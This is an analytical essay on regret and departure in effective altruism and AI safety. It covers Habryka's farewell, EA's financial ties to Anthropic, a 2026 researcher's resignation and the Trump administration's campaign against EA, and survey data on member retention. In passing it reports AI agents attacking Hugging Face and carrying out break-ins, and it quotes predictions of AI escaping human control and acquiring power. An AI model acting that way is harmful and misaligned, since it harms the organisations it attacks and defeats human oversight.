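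Habryka worried that much of his recent work had been "bad for the world", and gave the redesign of LessWrong as his main example. He feared that making the site look respectable had narrowed what people felt able to discuss there. Influential people had asked him to delete posts, or threaten action against them, without first trying to answer them. Some of these posts were about OpenAI not taking alignment seriously. He had also given in to pressure to keep interesting but socially awkward people out of the offices, which he called "probably a terrible mistake".

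He also offered a less flattering explanation for these feelings. He wrote that people whose surroundings become more professional often miss the old ways and invent elaborate reasons why they were better, and he thought some of this was probably happening to him. This is a good reason to be cautious about his nostalgia, but it doesn't affect whether RLHF attracted investment.

In his 2025 farewell to the EA Forum, he wrote that he was sad to leave so much that he had helped to build, and "even sadder to see my own actions indirectly contribute to much harm". He did not list the harms, but referred readers to two years of his comments. He ended more cautiously, saying he thought everyone involved had made a difference, but it was unclear whether the difference was good or bad.

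The farewell is mostly about money and accountability. He wrote that one large foundation now supplied so much of EA's funding that little independence remained, and that the foundation itself had lost some of its freedom and integrity. In his view, a closed group of leaders "with little history of intellectual contributions" decided what EA meant, while nearly everyone who had once led it had stepped back. He no longer saw how an argument posted on the forum could change AI safety research or AI policy. He added that anyone who tried to hold people to account could expect hostility, censure and loneliness.

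He again admitted taking part in what he criticised. He wrote that when he worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2015, "we frequently and routinely deployed highly adversarial strategies" to control how people understood EA, often to reduce the influence of the "internet weirdos" he now missed. So even the movement he remembers as open was less open than he would have liked.

Someone who worked on the forum for the centre thanked Habryka but disagreed with him. They knew of at least two cases in which people with power outside EA had acted on something they read on the forum, and they believed that people inside EA often felt unable to ignore criticism. Another member, who shared many of Habryka's views, thought this second point was bad news, since leaders who respond to criticism because it is popular will respond to bad criticism too. Some time later, a head of the forum's team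 announced their own departure and wrote that they no longer trusted the community to correct itself well. That statement supports Habryka's complaint more than the earlier reassurance.

Lightcone also found it hard to be independent. In 2022 its money came mainly from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and FTX's Future Fund. It had also bought a run-down Berkeley hotel with a loan of about $16 million from Jaan Tallinn, Anthropic's first lead investor. Lightcone's head, who thinks that one foundation has too much power and that Anthropic may have made the race worse, was relying on people from the same small group of funders. This doesn't make his criticism wrong, and it may be how he came to know the problem so well.

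Habryka never says outright why he kept working on AI risk, but his 2022 list suggests a reason. He thought that more time would considerably improve humanity's chance of survival, and that the movement should try to delay AI even if this meant conflict with the companies. He also believed that the rationalist community was better equipped to think sensibly about alignment, and that EA's aggressive recruiting had displaced it in the Bay Area. Those views are consistent with leaving EA but keeping LessWrong. In the farewell, he hopes to work out who was right "when the future is safe".

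### "Changing the world for the worse"

An anonymous 2026 essay with this title went further and described giving up on large ambitions altogether. Straight after college, the writer joined an EA organisation that worked with governments on projects costing tens of millions of dollars. The writer ran into a billionaire one day while fetching beans and rice from the office kitchen, and it seemed that they could do "absolutely anything".

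One writer was 26 when FTX collapsed. Around the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic were beginning to race each other, and the writer's friends who had spent years supporting AI safety became depressed because their main achievement now seemed to have been speeding up AI. The writer quit the same month and hasn't worked in the field since.

The writer was burned out and disillusioned when they decided to leave, and only later came to the argument about AI. For years they felt guilty for having selfishly chosen to be happy. The guilt lifted after a friend remarked that the best response to the danger of AI might be to stop working on AI at all. The writer now doesn't want a big impact without being certain it will be good, and thinks such certainty would be hubris.

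Certainty is too strict a condition, as the first commenter pointed out. Hardly anything worth doing would meet it, and even bed nets, the essay's example, would not. Some people fish with the nets, which pollutes the water, but according to the essay, researchers found this effect insignificant.

Several commenters looked for a weaker rule that would still explain why AI is different. One compared some attempts to change the world to a bet with a 50% chance of paying four times the stake and a 50% chance of losing it. The bet doubles your money on average, but anyone who stakes everything on it ten times in a row has less than one chance in a thousand of finishing with any money. The commenter added that people who take such risks with AI are also staking other people's lives without asking them.

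One commenter asked whether a parent who wants their child to live a long life should want strangers to act whenever an action looks good on balance, or only when they are reasonably sure it will help. The first rule would serve the child better if people's mistakes were as likely to be too gloomy as too hopeful, but the commenter doubted that mistakes about AI are so evenly distributed. There is a great deal of money in building AI quickly, and the problem is fascinating. Many people in AI safety also have friends at the companies, so arguments for building AI spread more easily among them, even if nobody lies. Because years may pass before anyone learns whether a project helped, nothing corrects the error. The commenter therefore preferred smaller projects whose results are visible soon.

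This is a better reason for leaving than the one in the essay. It explains how honest people could drift towards helping the companies, without assuming the greed that sapphire saw everywhere. It would also allow the writer to work with governments again, as long as somebody could measure the results.

### Anthropic's money and staff

*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) appeared on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic shares began trading. It argues that EA is too entangled with the AI industry, and too willing to let machines inherit the future, to lead the opposition to that industry, and that humanists should lead it instead. Connor Williams has no known earlier role in EA, so the essay is outside criticism rather than a case of regret, though its complaint is close to Habryka's.

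The ties include Tallinn's early investment and the marriage of Karnofsky, whom sapphire calls a major driver of EA's policy on AI, to the sister of Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei. In the same comment, sapphire says that Dustin Moskovitz, the billionaire who funds Open Philanthropy with his wife, has financial ties to the AI industry, and that criticising him while depending on EA money takes courage. A member who replied saw no strong protection in EA against such influence, but thought there was a significant chance that the people in power meant well and could resist it.

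Shultz (2026) writes in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that the IPO created billionaires and multimillionaires on Anthropic's staff who are effective altruists, or are at least curious about EA. Torres had predicted in September that it would bring billions of dollars to the movement, and calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" because Amodei was one of the first effective altruists. That description goes too far, because the company's largest private investors reportedly included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and well-known venture capital firms, and none of them invested to further EA.

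A conflict of interest can exist without anybody being dishonest. Suppose a nonprofit that gets most of its budget from Anthropic shareholders is deciding whether to campaign for a ban on superintelligence. The ban would probably reduce the value of the shares, and with it next year's donations. The nonprofit's director might sincerely conclude that a milder policy is more realistic. The ban would cost the donors nothing if they had already sold their shares, so the danger depends on how long Anthropic employees keep their stock and how much of it goes to groups that work on AI policy. A malaria charity could take the same money without this problem.

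### The defence of working inside

Many members take jobs at these companies because they think AI is dangerous. They reason that somebody is going to build it, and that the people who work there make many of the choices about how it behaves. If everyone who worries about extinction resigns, the companies will carry on with people who worry less. A commenter on the 2026 essay wrote that walking away "just hands the steering wheel" to whoever will take the biggest risks.

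Joe Carlsmith's career illustrates the movement's ties to AI companies. At Open Philanthropy he led a team that investigated what it called the "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad" hypotheses. At the end of October 2025 he left for Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude and the written principles behind it. He explained the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), where he also gave his views on safety-minded people working at AI companies. If millions of people are going to talk to Claude, it plausibly matters whether the person shaping its character has spent years thinking about how AI could go wrong.

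Whether an employee stays at an AI company or leaves matters little if a replacement would do nearly the same work. The defence of staying is therefore strongest for people with rare skills in jobs that directly affect safety, and weak for an engineer who makes the next model more capable. But the two kinds of job are hard to separate. *What just happened?* argues that the alignment community let the distinction blur over the years because its members were afraid to criticise powerful people in public and too ready to assume good faith.

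Anthropic pays some of its staff to look for its mistakes. A member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team asked outsiders where the company might be going wrong on safety, and promised to read every answer. People suggested appointing truly independent members to the trust that oversees the company, and clarifying what it had promised in its early years about not advancing the state of the art. The employee had said in advance that "Anthropic should just shut down" was not a very useful answer because they had heard it before. Whether the company should shut down is the main question for the members who have left, and an employee is badly placed to pursue it.

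Few members openly want to speed AI up. In one survey of EA Forum users, 39% wanted a pause now or no AGI ever, and only 5% wanted to accelerate AGI in a safe American lab. A forum critic accepted those figures but said they didn't address the complaint, which was about people who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more and still stay friendly with AI companies or take salaries from them.

Some of those employees eventually resign over the danger, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic in September 2026. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) attributes his departure partly to a planned media campaign. Those who stay could strengthen their case by pointing to decisions that would have gone differently without them. Anthropic's delays in releasing Claude and Mythos are the best public candidates, but determining whether worried staff caused them would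 require the company's internal records.

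## Distancing from effective altruism under political attack in 2026

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 drew a huge audience, and within a week the Trump administration was attacking EA by name. Until then, members had mostly risked losing friends, grants and jobs by criticising the movement. After the attacks, people in business and politics had something to lose by being associated with it, which makes it harder to tell why someone denies belonging to it.

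### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). He wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and that neither company was "acting responsibly". He was most worried about AI that improves itself. He predicted superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources" (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*). He also wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over.

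By 13 September the thread had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's announcement that he was leaving OpenAI. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), a hostile history of the rationalists, reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everybody within a decade at more than one in ten. More than two dozen members of Congress called for action, while Elon Musk called the episode a psy-op.

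Coxon explained himself further in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares, so he left with none. He said he had not seen the company compromise on safety, but he worried that a company under pressure to race will eventually "cut corners", and that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead. He still held equity in OpenAI, so he might have gained from embarrassing its rival, but he had accused both companies of recklessness, and the slowdown he seemed to want would reduce the value of both.

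PBS News Hour reported that he no longer wanted to take part in developing AI that could escape human control, but he did not tell Axios that he wished he had never done the work. So far, he has resigned without publicly expressing regret. If he does regret those three years, it would be because of the work's effects, since pretraining makes models more capable and he still believes that capable models could kill everyone. He left an AI company because of the movement's central fear, and he plans to go on spreading it. According to Goertzel, he told TIME that he hoped to do work "in that vein", referring to the group that wrote *AI 2027*.

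### The administration's campaign

Several heads of AI companies responded to the alarm by asking for a slower pace. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman and Musk also endorsed finding ways to pace development. paddo criticized Amodei's response as a plan to keep building.

On Monday 14 September, President Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax". On social media he compared the fear of AI to "Russiagate" and to his own impeachments. Early that week an account of the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House reposted it. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that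 EA and the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Scribner reported that David Sacks, a Trump adviser who had earlier run the administration's AI policy, described organisations linked to EA as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation.

On 17 September, Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, described officials casting effective altruists as the enemy. The following week, a memo circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work at the White House. The adviser wrote that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The adviser named Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela,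 Anthropic's president, among the people who built the EA network, and called their ties "the Anthropic knot". The adviser also listed abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds as reasons for conservatives to dislike EA, but did not directly connect the Amodeis to any of them.

The Department of War's post was probably a response to earlier events, although *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) calls it "seemingly unprompted" and treats it as the start of the conflict. The post appeared less than a week after Coxon's thread and days after the industry's leaders had asked for a slowdown. The administration opposed a slowdown because it feared losing ground to China and upsetting a stock market that AI shares had lifted. Forlini describes the attack on EA as a way to discredit the wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. That explanation fits the targets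 better than a dispute over EA's work on malaria nets would. Altman had also asked for a slower pace, but Trump's allies found Amodei an easier opponent because of his politics and history.

The attack probably did not work. In a Politico poll soon afterwards, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. However, one poll cannot separate the effect of the attack from that of Coxon's warning, which reached people at almost the same time.

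Much of the coverage was hostile, and because criticism came from both right and left, moving away from one political party would not have spared anyone associated with EA. The New York Post called EA a "wacky cult", and the conservative Daily Caller called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel". Criticism from the left had a different basis. Gyauch-Lewis argued in The New Republic that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced EA because it justified hoarding their wealth. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous".

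### Rival charges of coordination

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had known Yudkowsky as a teenager, at first largely believed Coxon's story. On 15 September, after his son had looked into Coxon's background, Goertzel published a different account, describing Coxon as a "long-time AGI doomer" who had joined the companies with his mind already made up and had timed his departure. He wrote that the resignation appeared to be part of a "well orchestrated media manipulation strategy" by an organised ideological group.

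Most of Goertzel's evidence is biographical. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from two EA funds. In 2022 Coxon received $20,159 from a scholarship programme for work on the long-term future, according to one research group's reading of the records of Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation. Goertzel concedes that the exact figure is "online gossip at this point". He adds that 80,000 Hours had long advised people who wanted influence to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within.

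If these details are right, Coxon probably feared AI before he trained any models, and readers were wrong to imagine an ordinary engineer waking up to the danger. But a scholarship four years earlier can't show that anyone planned the announcement. To show that, Goertzel would need evidence such as messages between Coxon and an advocacy group from before 8 September, or advance briefings to journalists. He also concedes that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". His version would give Coxon more to regret, because Coxon would have spent three years making models more capable while already believing they might be deadly.

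Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks Coxon was "totally unaware of what was going to come". AI researchers had resigned over safety before without attracting much attention. Lambert argues that public unease had been building all year, as OpenAI's systems attacked the company Hugging Face and startling results appeared in mathematics, so one more resignation was enough to trigger a large reaction. Lambert cannot know what Coxon expected either, but this account explains the size of the audience, which planning alone would not. Coxon might also have asked some friends to share his posts and still been astonished by the response.

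Coxon does not seem to have publicly answered Goertzel's charge that he was promoting a cause. He had written in his first thread that the industry's fear was "not a marketing stunt", and he told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", but both remarks address the suspicion that he was promoting Anthropic.

Goertzel was the Singularity Institute's director of research in the late 2000s, before it became MIRI, and he now counts MIRI among the movement's "harder-line wing". In a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, he argued for accelerating AI, called the orthogonality thesis "dishonest" and compared alignment to good parenting. He runs ventures that aim to build AGI, and a slowdown would presumably hurt them, but his disagreement with the institute's ideas looks sincere and long-standing. Although he opposes a movement he once worked alongside,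 he doesn't say in his essay on Coxon that he regrets that work.

Others made the same accusation against the movement's opponents. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling EA a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine rose sharply right after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or political groups that the AI industry supports.

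Johnston's evidence is better than Goertzel's because it covers what people did that month. But Johnston searched for accounts that were pushing this message, so the results could not show what share of all criticism came from insiders. Criticism would also be expected to rise suddenly after a huge news story even if the critics had never spoken to one another. Johnston found heavy posting by commentators with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who dismissed the fear as hype. Both sides had organised, well-funded groups, and whether AI is dangerous does not depend on either charge of coordination.

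### What the Amodeis have said

The memo was an attempt to link the Amodeis to EA, from which Anthropic had been trying to distance itself for some time. In a 2025 Wired article, Daniela Amodei said of EA, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined Anthropic early and helps write Claude's principles, said EA was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has insisted in press interviews that he is not a member.

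An AFP story carried by eNCA in November 2026 described Dario Amodei as a key figure in EA's early days who now distances himself from it. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and now works at Anthropic. TIME found deep ties to EA among Anthropic's early staff and funders. But Scribner reports that neither Amodei has ever identified as an effective altruist.

All of this can be true at once, because people can work closely with a movement without adopting its name. Daniela Amodei rejected only a word, in the present tense, and we can't infer her beliefs from her husband's career. A caption to the AFP story claims that Dario Amodei "now denies any link". The record would contradict such a denial, but the denials that Curi and Caputo report don't go that far.

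Amodei has not renounced his fears about AI. He agreed with Coxon and called for a slower pace days before the administration turned on him, and it made him its main example of a "doomer" because of those statements. If he had wanted only to please Washington, he could have played down the danger, as other technology executives did. One senior official told Curi and Caputo that months earlier, when Anthropic staff asked about a meeting with Trump, White House officials had advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for him.

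### Three reasons to disown a label

People may deny belonging to a movement because they have changed their minds, because they never belonged in any strong sense, or because the name has become a liability. The first reason is close to regret, but it has the least support in the Amodeis' case. People in this survey who changed their minds can usually name what they gave up. Turner explained what was wrong with his picture of reward, and Habryka listed the ways he thought his work had done harm. Neither Amodei has named a belief they once shared with EA and now reject, at least in the remarks reporters have quoted. Dario Amodei's statements on extinction suggest that he kept the belief that matters most here.

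It is harder to tell whether Daniela Amodei's statement reflected a loose tie to effective altruism or self-protection. She spoke to Wired in 2025, so the campaign of September 2026 cannot explain what she said. But FTX had collapsed in 2022, and its founder's conviction had already given any company a reason to avoid the label, so self-protection remains possible.

Some of the movement's main institutions had also kept their distance from EA before the attack. In a March 2025 comment on *Ozzie Gooen's Quick takes*, a running thread on the EA Forum, Gooen (2020) gave his impression that Open Philanthropy funded most EA activity but tried not to take responsibility for EA and did not claim to be "highly EA" itself. If this one member's impression was right, people at the centre of EA already had a well-established habit of standing slightly apart from it, and doing so had practical uses even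 without political scrutiny.

By September 2026 the commercial reason to deny ties to effective altruism was much stronger, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors had cause to worry about a feud with the president. A denial under those conditions is weak evidence that an executive's ties were loose. If, for example, 90% of executives with loose ties would deny belonging, and 80% of those with close ties would also deny it because so much money was at stake, a denial should barely change your opinion about which kind of executive made it.

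A statement is more informative when the speaker loses something by making it. Habryka gave up a forum he had helped to build. Daniela Amodei's remark probably irritated some of Anthropic's employees, many of whom came from the movement, but was unlikely to lose the company any customers. Older records would be better evidence still. Someone who called themselves an effective altruist in 2012 and signed the pledge had more than a loose tie to the movement, even if they now say they were never one. A denial today is believable from someone who avoided the name even when it was fashionable and could have helped them. It would also help to know whether people describe their past the same way to effective altruists as to a business magazine.

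From what is public, it seems most likely that the effective altruist label never quite fit the Amodeis and that they had good commercial reasons to say so often. They have expressed no regret, and it would be unfair to read any into their words.

There is little sign that other former members rushed to disown EA that autumn. AFP's story, published two months into the campaign, names only Dario Amodei as distancing himself. This is weak evidence, because people who quietly remove EA from their online biographies do not make the news. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, noticed instead that much of the movement "isn't speaking up". Many of those who kept quiet may have been afraid, busy, or glad that the attack was about AI and not their own work on malaria.

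Some people who say "I'm not an effective altruist" are not disowning a past involvement, because they never had one. Olvera points out that AI safety now has its own training programmes and that many people join because they care about AI, with no interest in EA. In practice, the field is becoming a separate movement.

### Members who defended EA

A book about EA prompted Abi Olvera, then a diplomat in west Africa, to fly to California for the movement's 2017 conference. In an essay published on 8 October, Olvera answered the administration by listing results that had little to do with AI. Donors connected to EA had paid for the final trial of a cheap malaria vaccine, helped to ban the pesticides most often used in suicides, and given early money to campaigns for building more housing. GiveWell estimates that the donations it directs have saved about 340,000 lives.

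Olvera defended EA partly by separating it from the people the administration was attacking. Olvera calls the "doomers", who think AI is more likely than not to wipe out humanity, a "loud minority". After many conversations, Olvera suspects that more of them privately believe the chance is smaller and "convey certainty to spur action". This is a serious accusation to base on private conversations, and the essay names nobody. The accusation also does not address the main worry. Hubinger agreed with Coxon even though his estimate of somewhat over 10% would keep him out of Olvera's loud minority.

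Peter Singer was less apologetic. On 20 October, Singer (2026) wrote in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* that the slogan revealed more about the Department of War than about the movement he had helped to launch. He contrasted the lives GiveWell's donors had saved with the administration's cuts to foreign aid, which he blamed for hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths. He also defended the work on AI, arguing that effective altruists had warned a decade earlier that AI might not follow our wishes, and that recent break-ins by AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had shown they were right. But he too added, "I am not an AI doomer."

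Singer's argument about aid is a good reply to officials who accuse EA of neglecting people, but it doesn't answer the complaint that a few donors have too much influence over AI policy. People inside the movement had made that complaint long before Trump's advisers took an interest. Singer also cites majority support for EA among people who know what it stands for, though people who choose to learn about a movement may be friendlier to it than everyone else. In a comment on the essay, a reader named Vasant Dhar worried about the effective altruists running technology companies, who seemed to alternate between "utopia, warnings, and self-flagellation" and left most people confused.

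Defending EA probably did Singer little harm, because his reputation has rested on these ideas for half a century. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism had no real choice, since defending EA is part of his job. He told AFP that EA's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them", and treated the attention as a chance to explain them. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thought it was good that EA had no leader, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

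Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, had less reason to speak up. AFP met him at an EA conference in New York in mid-October, a month into the campaign. He said he had been sceptical when AI first became one of EA's main causes and had found it "a little bit off-putting", but that he had been "totally wrong about it". Most people in this survey changed their minds in the opposite direction.

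## How common public regret is

Roko, Alterman, Turner, sapphire and Habryka each expressed some kind of regret, but five people in fifteen years are too few to show that regret is common. Thousands of others have passed through EA in that time, and most never explained themselves in public. The best figures come from the EA Survey, although it provides little information about rationalists or AI researchers who never joined EA.

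Most members who answer the EA Survey are content. Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022*, which had 3,567 respondents, reports an average satisfaction with the community of 7.16 out of 10, down slightly from 7.26 in 2020. It also reports that 84.1% thought they were likely to still be involved in three years, 10.9% gave about even odds and 5.1% thought it unlikely. Answers in 2024 were almost the same, with satisfaction at 7.11 and 4.7% thinking it unlikely that they would still be involved.

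### Doubts after FTX

The collapse of FTX shook members' confidence in EA's leaders more than in its principles. *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, by Rethink Priorities, the research group that runs the EA Survey, covers 1,312 people who answered extra questions in December 2022, a month after the exchange failed. They rated their satisfaction about half a point lower than they remembered it being before the crisis. The crisis gave 58% of them concerns about EA's central organisations and 55% concerns about the community and its norms. Only 25% had new concerns about EA's principles or philosophy, and 66% said they had none. The most engaged members worried more than others about the organisations and less about the principles.

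If those doubts later turned into regret, most of it would be about the community. But a concern is much weaker than a regret, and more people in the same survey thought EA had responded well to the crisis (47%) than badly (21%).

A year later, average satisfaction was slightly lower, at 6.77 compared with 6.99 just after the collapse. The later figure comes from *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, in which Moss, Elsey and Sleegers analysed answers that 398 people gave between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024. Of the respondents, 39% said their engagement had fallen over the year, 29% said it had risen and 31% reported no change.

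The survey also invited people to give reasons for being dissatisfied, and 304 did. They could name several, and no single complaint dominated. The shares calling each one very important were:

- How EA chooses between causes: 22%
- Leadership: 20%
- Diversity, inclusion and fairness: 19%
- Scandals of any kind: 18%
- Too much focus on AI, extinction risk or the far future: 16%

FTX itself was a very important reason in only 13% of these answers. The members who left in 2023 and 2024 also wrote more about EA's priorities than about the fraud.

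The most common change in behaviour was to stop using the name "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas, which 31% of all respondents had done. They did so nearly three years before the Trump administration made the label a political liability. Only 4.3% had stopped working on EA projects, and 2.5% had stopped donating. Much of the distancing from EA therefore seems to come from people who still agree with it.

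Some respondents had taken both surveys, so Moss and his colleagues could compare the satisfaction they reported at the time with what they later remembered. Just after the collapse, they rated their satisfaction at 7.4 on average. A year later, they recalled it as 6.9. They may have been thinking of a low point some weeks after the collapse, when more of the scandal was known, or their later disappointment may have affected their memory. Former members who describe how unhappy they were years ago could make the same mistake, which is a reason to prefer statements made at the time.

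### The people surveys miss

People who have left a movement rarely fill in its surveys, so average satisfaction can rise simply because unhappy members leave. Suppose 900 members rate their satisfaction at 7.5 and 100 rate it at 3, for an average of 7.05. If the 100 unhappy members leave and the others' ratings stay the same, the average rises to 7.5. Rethink Priorities warns about this problem, as do Sleegers and Moss, though Rethink Priorities adds that angry members might also be keener to respond.

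Some evidence suggests that unhappy members stay. In 2024, respondents who had joined before 2010 reported an average satisfaction of 6.25, compared with 7.55 for those who had joined that year. If disappointed people always left quickly, the longest-standing members should have been the most satisfied. Either members become less satisfied over time, or the earliest ones were less satisfied from the start.

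Hurford, in *EA Survey 2018 Series*, estimated how many people leave effective altruism by comparing editions of the survey. About 1,500 people took it in 2014, but only 885 respondents in 2018 said they had joined by 2014. This suggests that about 60% of members remain after four to five years. Matching email addresses gave only 16%, but people change addresses or leave the question blank, so Hurford put most weight on the 60% estimate.

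That is equivalent to losing about 11% of members a year, or about 29% over three years. Yet only 5.1% of respondents in 2022 thought they were unlikely to stay that long. Part of the gap must come from people who remain in EA but stop taking the survey. Respondents also tend to be more engaged than other members. Even so, members probably underestimate how likely they are to drift away.

Other attempts followed particular groups, mostly small ones:

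| Group | Sample | Period | Test for staying | Share who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early volunteers and staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism | 17 | 2011–2020 | Still involved in some way | 82% |
| People one member met during a first year in EA | 38 | 5 years, to 2018 | About as committed as before | 45% |
| Guests at a weekend retreat | 69 | 2014–2020 | At least keeping up a pledge to donate | About 86% |
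| EA Survey respondents | About 1,500 | 2014–2018 | Still represented in the survey | About 60% |

The results differ partly because the groups were measured differently. In the second group, most of the very committed people whose commitment fell stayed involved but cut their giving from about half their income, or an equivalent effort, to about a tenth. Social ties also matter. Six years after the retreat, one of the 24 speakers had dropped out, compared with a fifth of the other guests. People who knew the members did most of the counting, and friends who stay are easier to track. All four groups also predate the FTX scandal, so they can't show how a scandal affects retention.

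Asking members about people they know who have left avoids part of the problem. In the 2019 EA Survey, 27% of respondents knew somebody who had been engaged and no longer was. Among those with more than ten close contacts in EA, 72% did. Respondents could choose more than one explanation for the person's departure. The most common were lack of interest in the ideas (31%) and bad experiences with other members (30%), followed by having no concrete way to act on EA (28%), lacking friends who shared the interest (25%) and changes in life circumstances (21%).

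Hurford guesses that most people leave for ordinary reasons, such as graduating, having a child or moving to another town. He himself drifted out of the atheist movement because it no longer interested him. The 2019 answers only partly support his guess. If nearly a third of these departures really involved bad experiences, private regret about the community may be much more common than published regret. But these explanations are second-hand, and someone who has lost interest might find it easier to blame the people in the community.

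### Pledges that lapse in silence

Giving What We Can has better records because pledgers can log their donations. In *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025), the share of pledgers who record a gift t years after signing follows the formula

P(t) = 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52^t.

The share starts at 59%, falls to 44% after one year and 36% after two, then declines more slowly to about 29% after five. Most of the drop comes in the first two years, when pledgers have had little time to become disillusioned.

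Recording donations is optional, and some people give for years without reporting it. But when Giving What We Can surveyed pledgers who don't record their gifts, it found no meaningful sign that most of them were donating. Whitfield estimates that all pledgers together give only about 14% more than the records show.

Very few pledgers formally withdraw. About 1,500 people signed the pledge in 2023 and 2024, and the total number of pledges rose by 1,347, which suggests that roughly 150 ended in those two years. By the formula, about 600 of the 1,500 new signers would have recorded nothing even in their first year. In 2014, the organisation found that 1.7% of members left each year, while another 4.7% stopped answering its messages. If most people who give up a lifelong pledge don't tell the organisation, public essays about giving it up are presumably rarer still.

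### How many leavers publish an exit post

Nobody seems to keep a count of exit posts, so any estimate has to rest on assumptions. Mine would be no better than yours, but these three are at least explicit:

- **Members:** 3,567, the number who took the 2022 EA Survey. The real number is higher.
- **Departures:** 11% a year, from Hurford's estimate that 60% remain after about four and a half years.
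- **Exit posts:** 10 a year. This is a guess, set well above the one or two that attract wide attention in a typical year.

About 390 people would then leave each year. If 10 of them a year published a post, that would be about 2.5%, and if 30 did, about 8%. Both shares would be smaller if the membership were larger.

The share is probably higher among people who were deeply involved. If there are 2,000 of them and a fifth leave over five years, about 80 leave each year. If they wrote all 10 posts, about one in eight of those leaving would have published a farewell. But some exit posts come from people who were only loosely involved. The Nonlinear Library, which turns forum posts into audio, carried one by a member who had never been very active on the forum and called their own contributions "negligible".

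Regret must be rarer than the number of exit posts suggests, because many of these posts contain criticism but no regret. Some departures are also temporary. LotteG, who discovered EA as a first-year student in 2016, describes leaving it and coming back in *There and back again* (2024).

Exit posts are nevertheless familiar enough that members parody them. Jackson Wagner's farewell to EA after "13 years" is tagged April Fools' Day, so anyone counting farewells by title would wrongly count him as having left.

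### Growth since the scandal

EA shrank after FTX's collapse and then recovered. The number of people engaging with the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes declined moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20 to 25% in 2025, according to the Centre's *Building sustainable momentum*. Its *CEA is growing again* reports that attendance at its EA Global conferences rose from 2,294 to 2,943. New pledges to give a tenth of income grew by 24% in 2025, according to Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*.

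The movement seems to have kept growing through the political attacks of 2026. AFP described it in November as "still growing", and Robinson told the agency, "We're on an up right now," citing attendance at the October conference in New York (eNCA). This evidence is weaker than the 2025 figures because he runs the organisation behind the conference and the story includes no numbers.

A movement can grow even if the number of people leaving it doesn't fall. A group of 1,000 that loses 110 members and recruits 360 grows by 25%. Giving What We Can found that pledgers were dropping out faster than it had previously estimated, even as new ones signed up. A growing movement can therefore produce more regretful former members each year even if each person who joins is no more likely to regret it.

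### People who regret their doubts

The best-known people warning about AI showed little sign of regret at the end of 2025, even though OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users that August and officials in Washington were saying that predictions of imminent AGI had been wrong. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, written to accompany an article in MIT Technology Review, draws on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance, including Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and former OpenAI board member Helen Toner.

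All 20 interviewees seem to have remained committed to the cause. Most had come to expect dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before, but they did not think this weakened the case for acting. Toner said that even AGI within 30 years would justify having a lot of people work on the problem. The interviews show that a public setback did not weaken the commitment of the field's leading figures, but they can't show how many less prominent people had left, because the journalist sought people who still spoke for AI safety.

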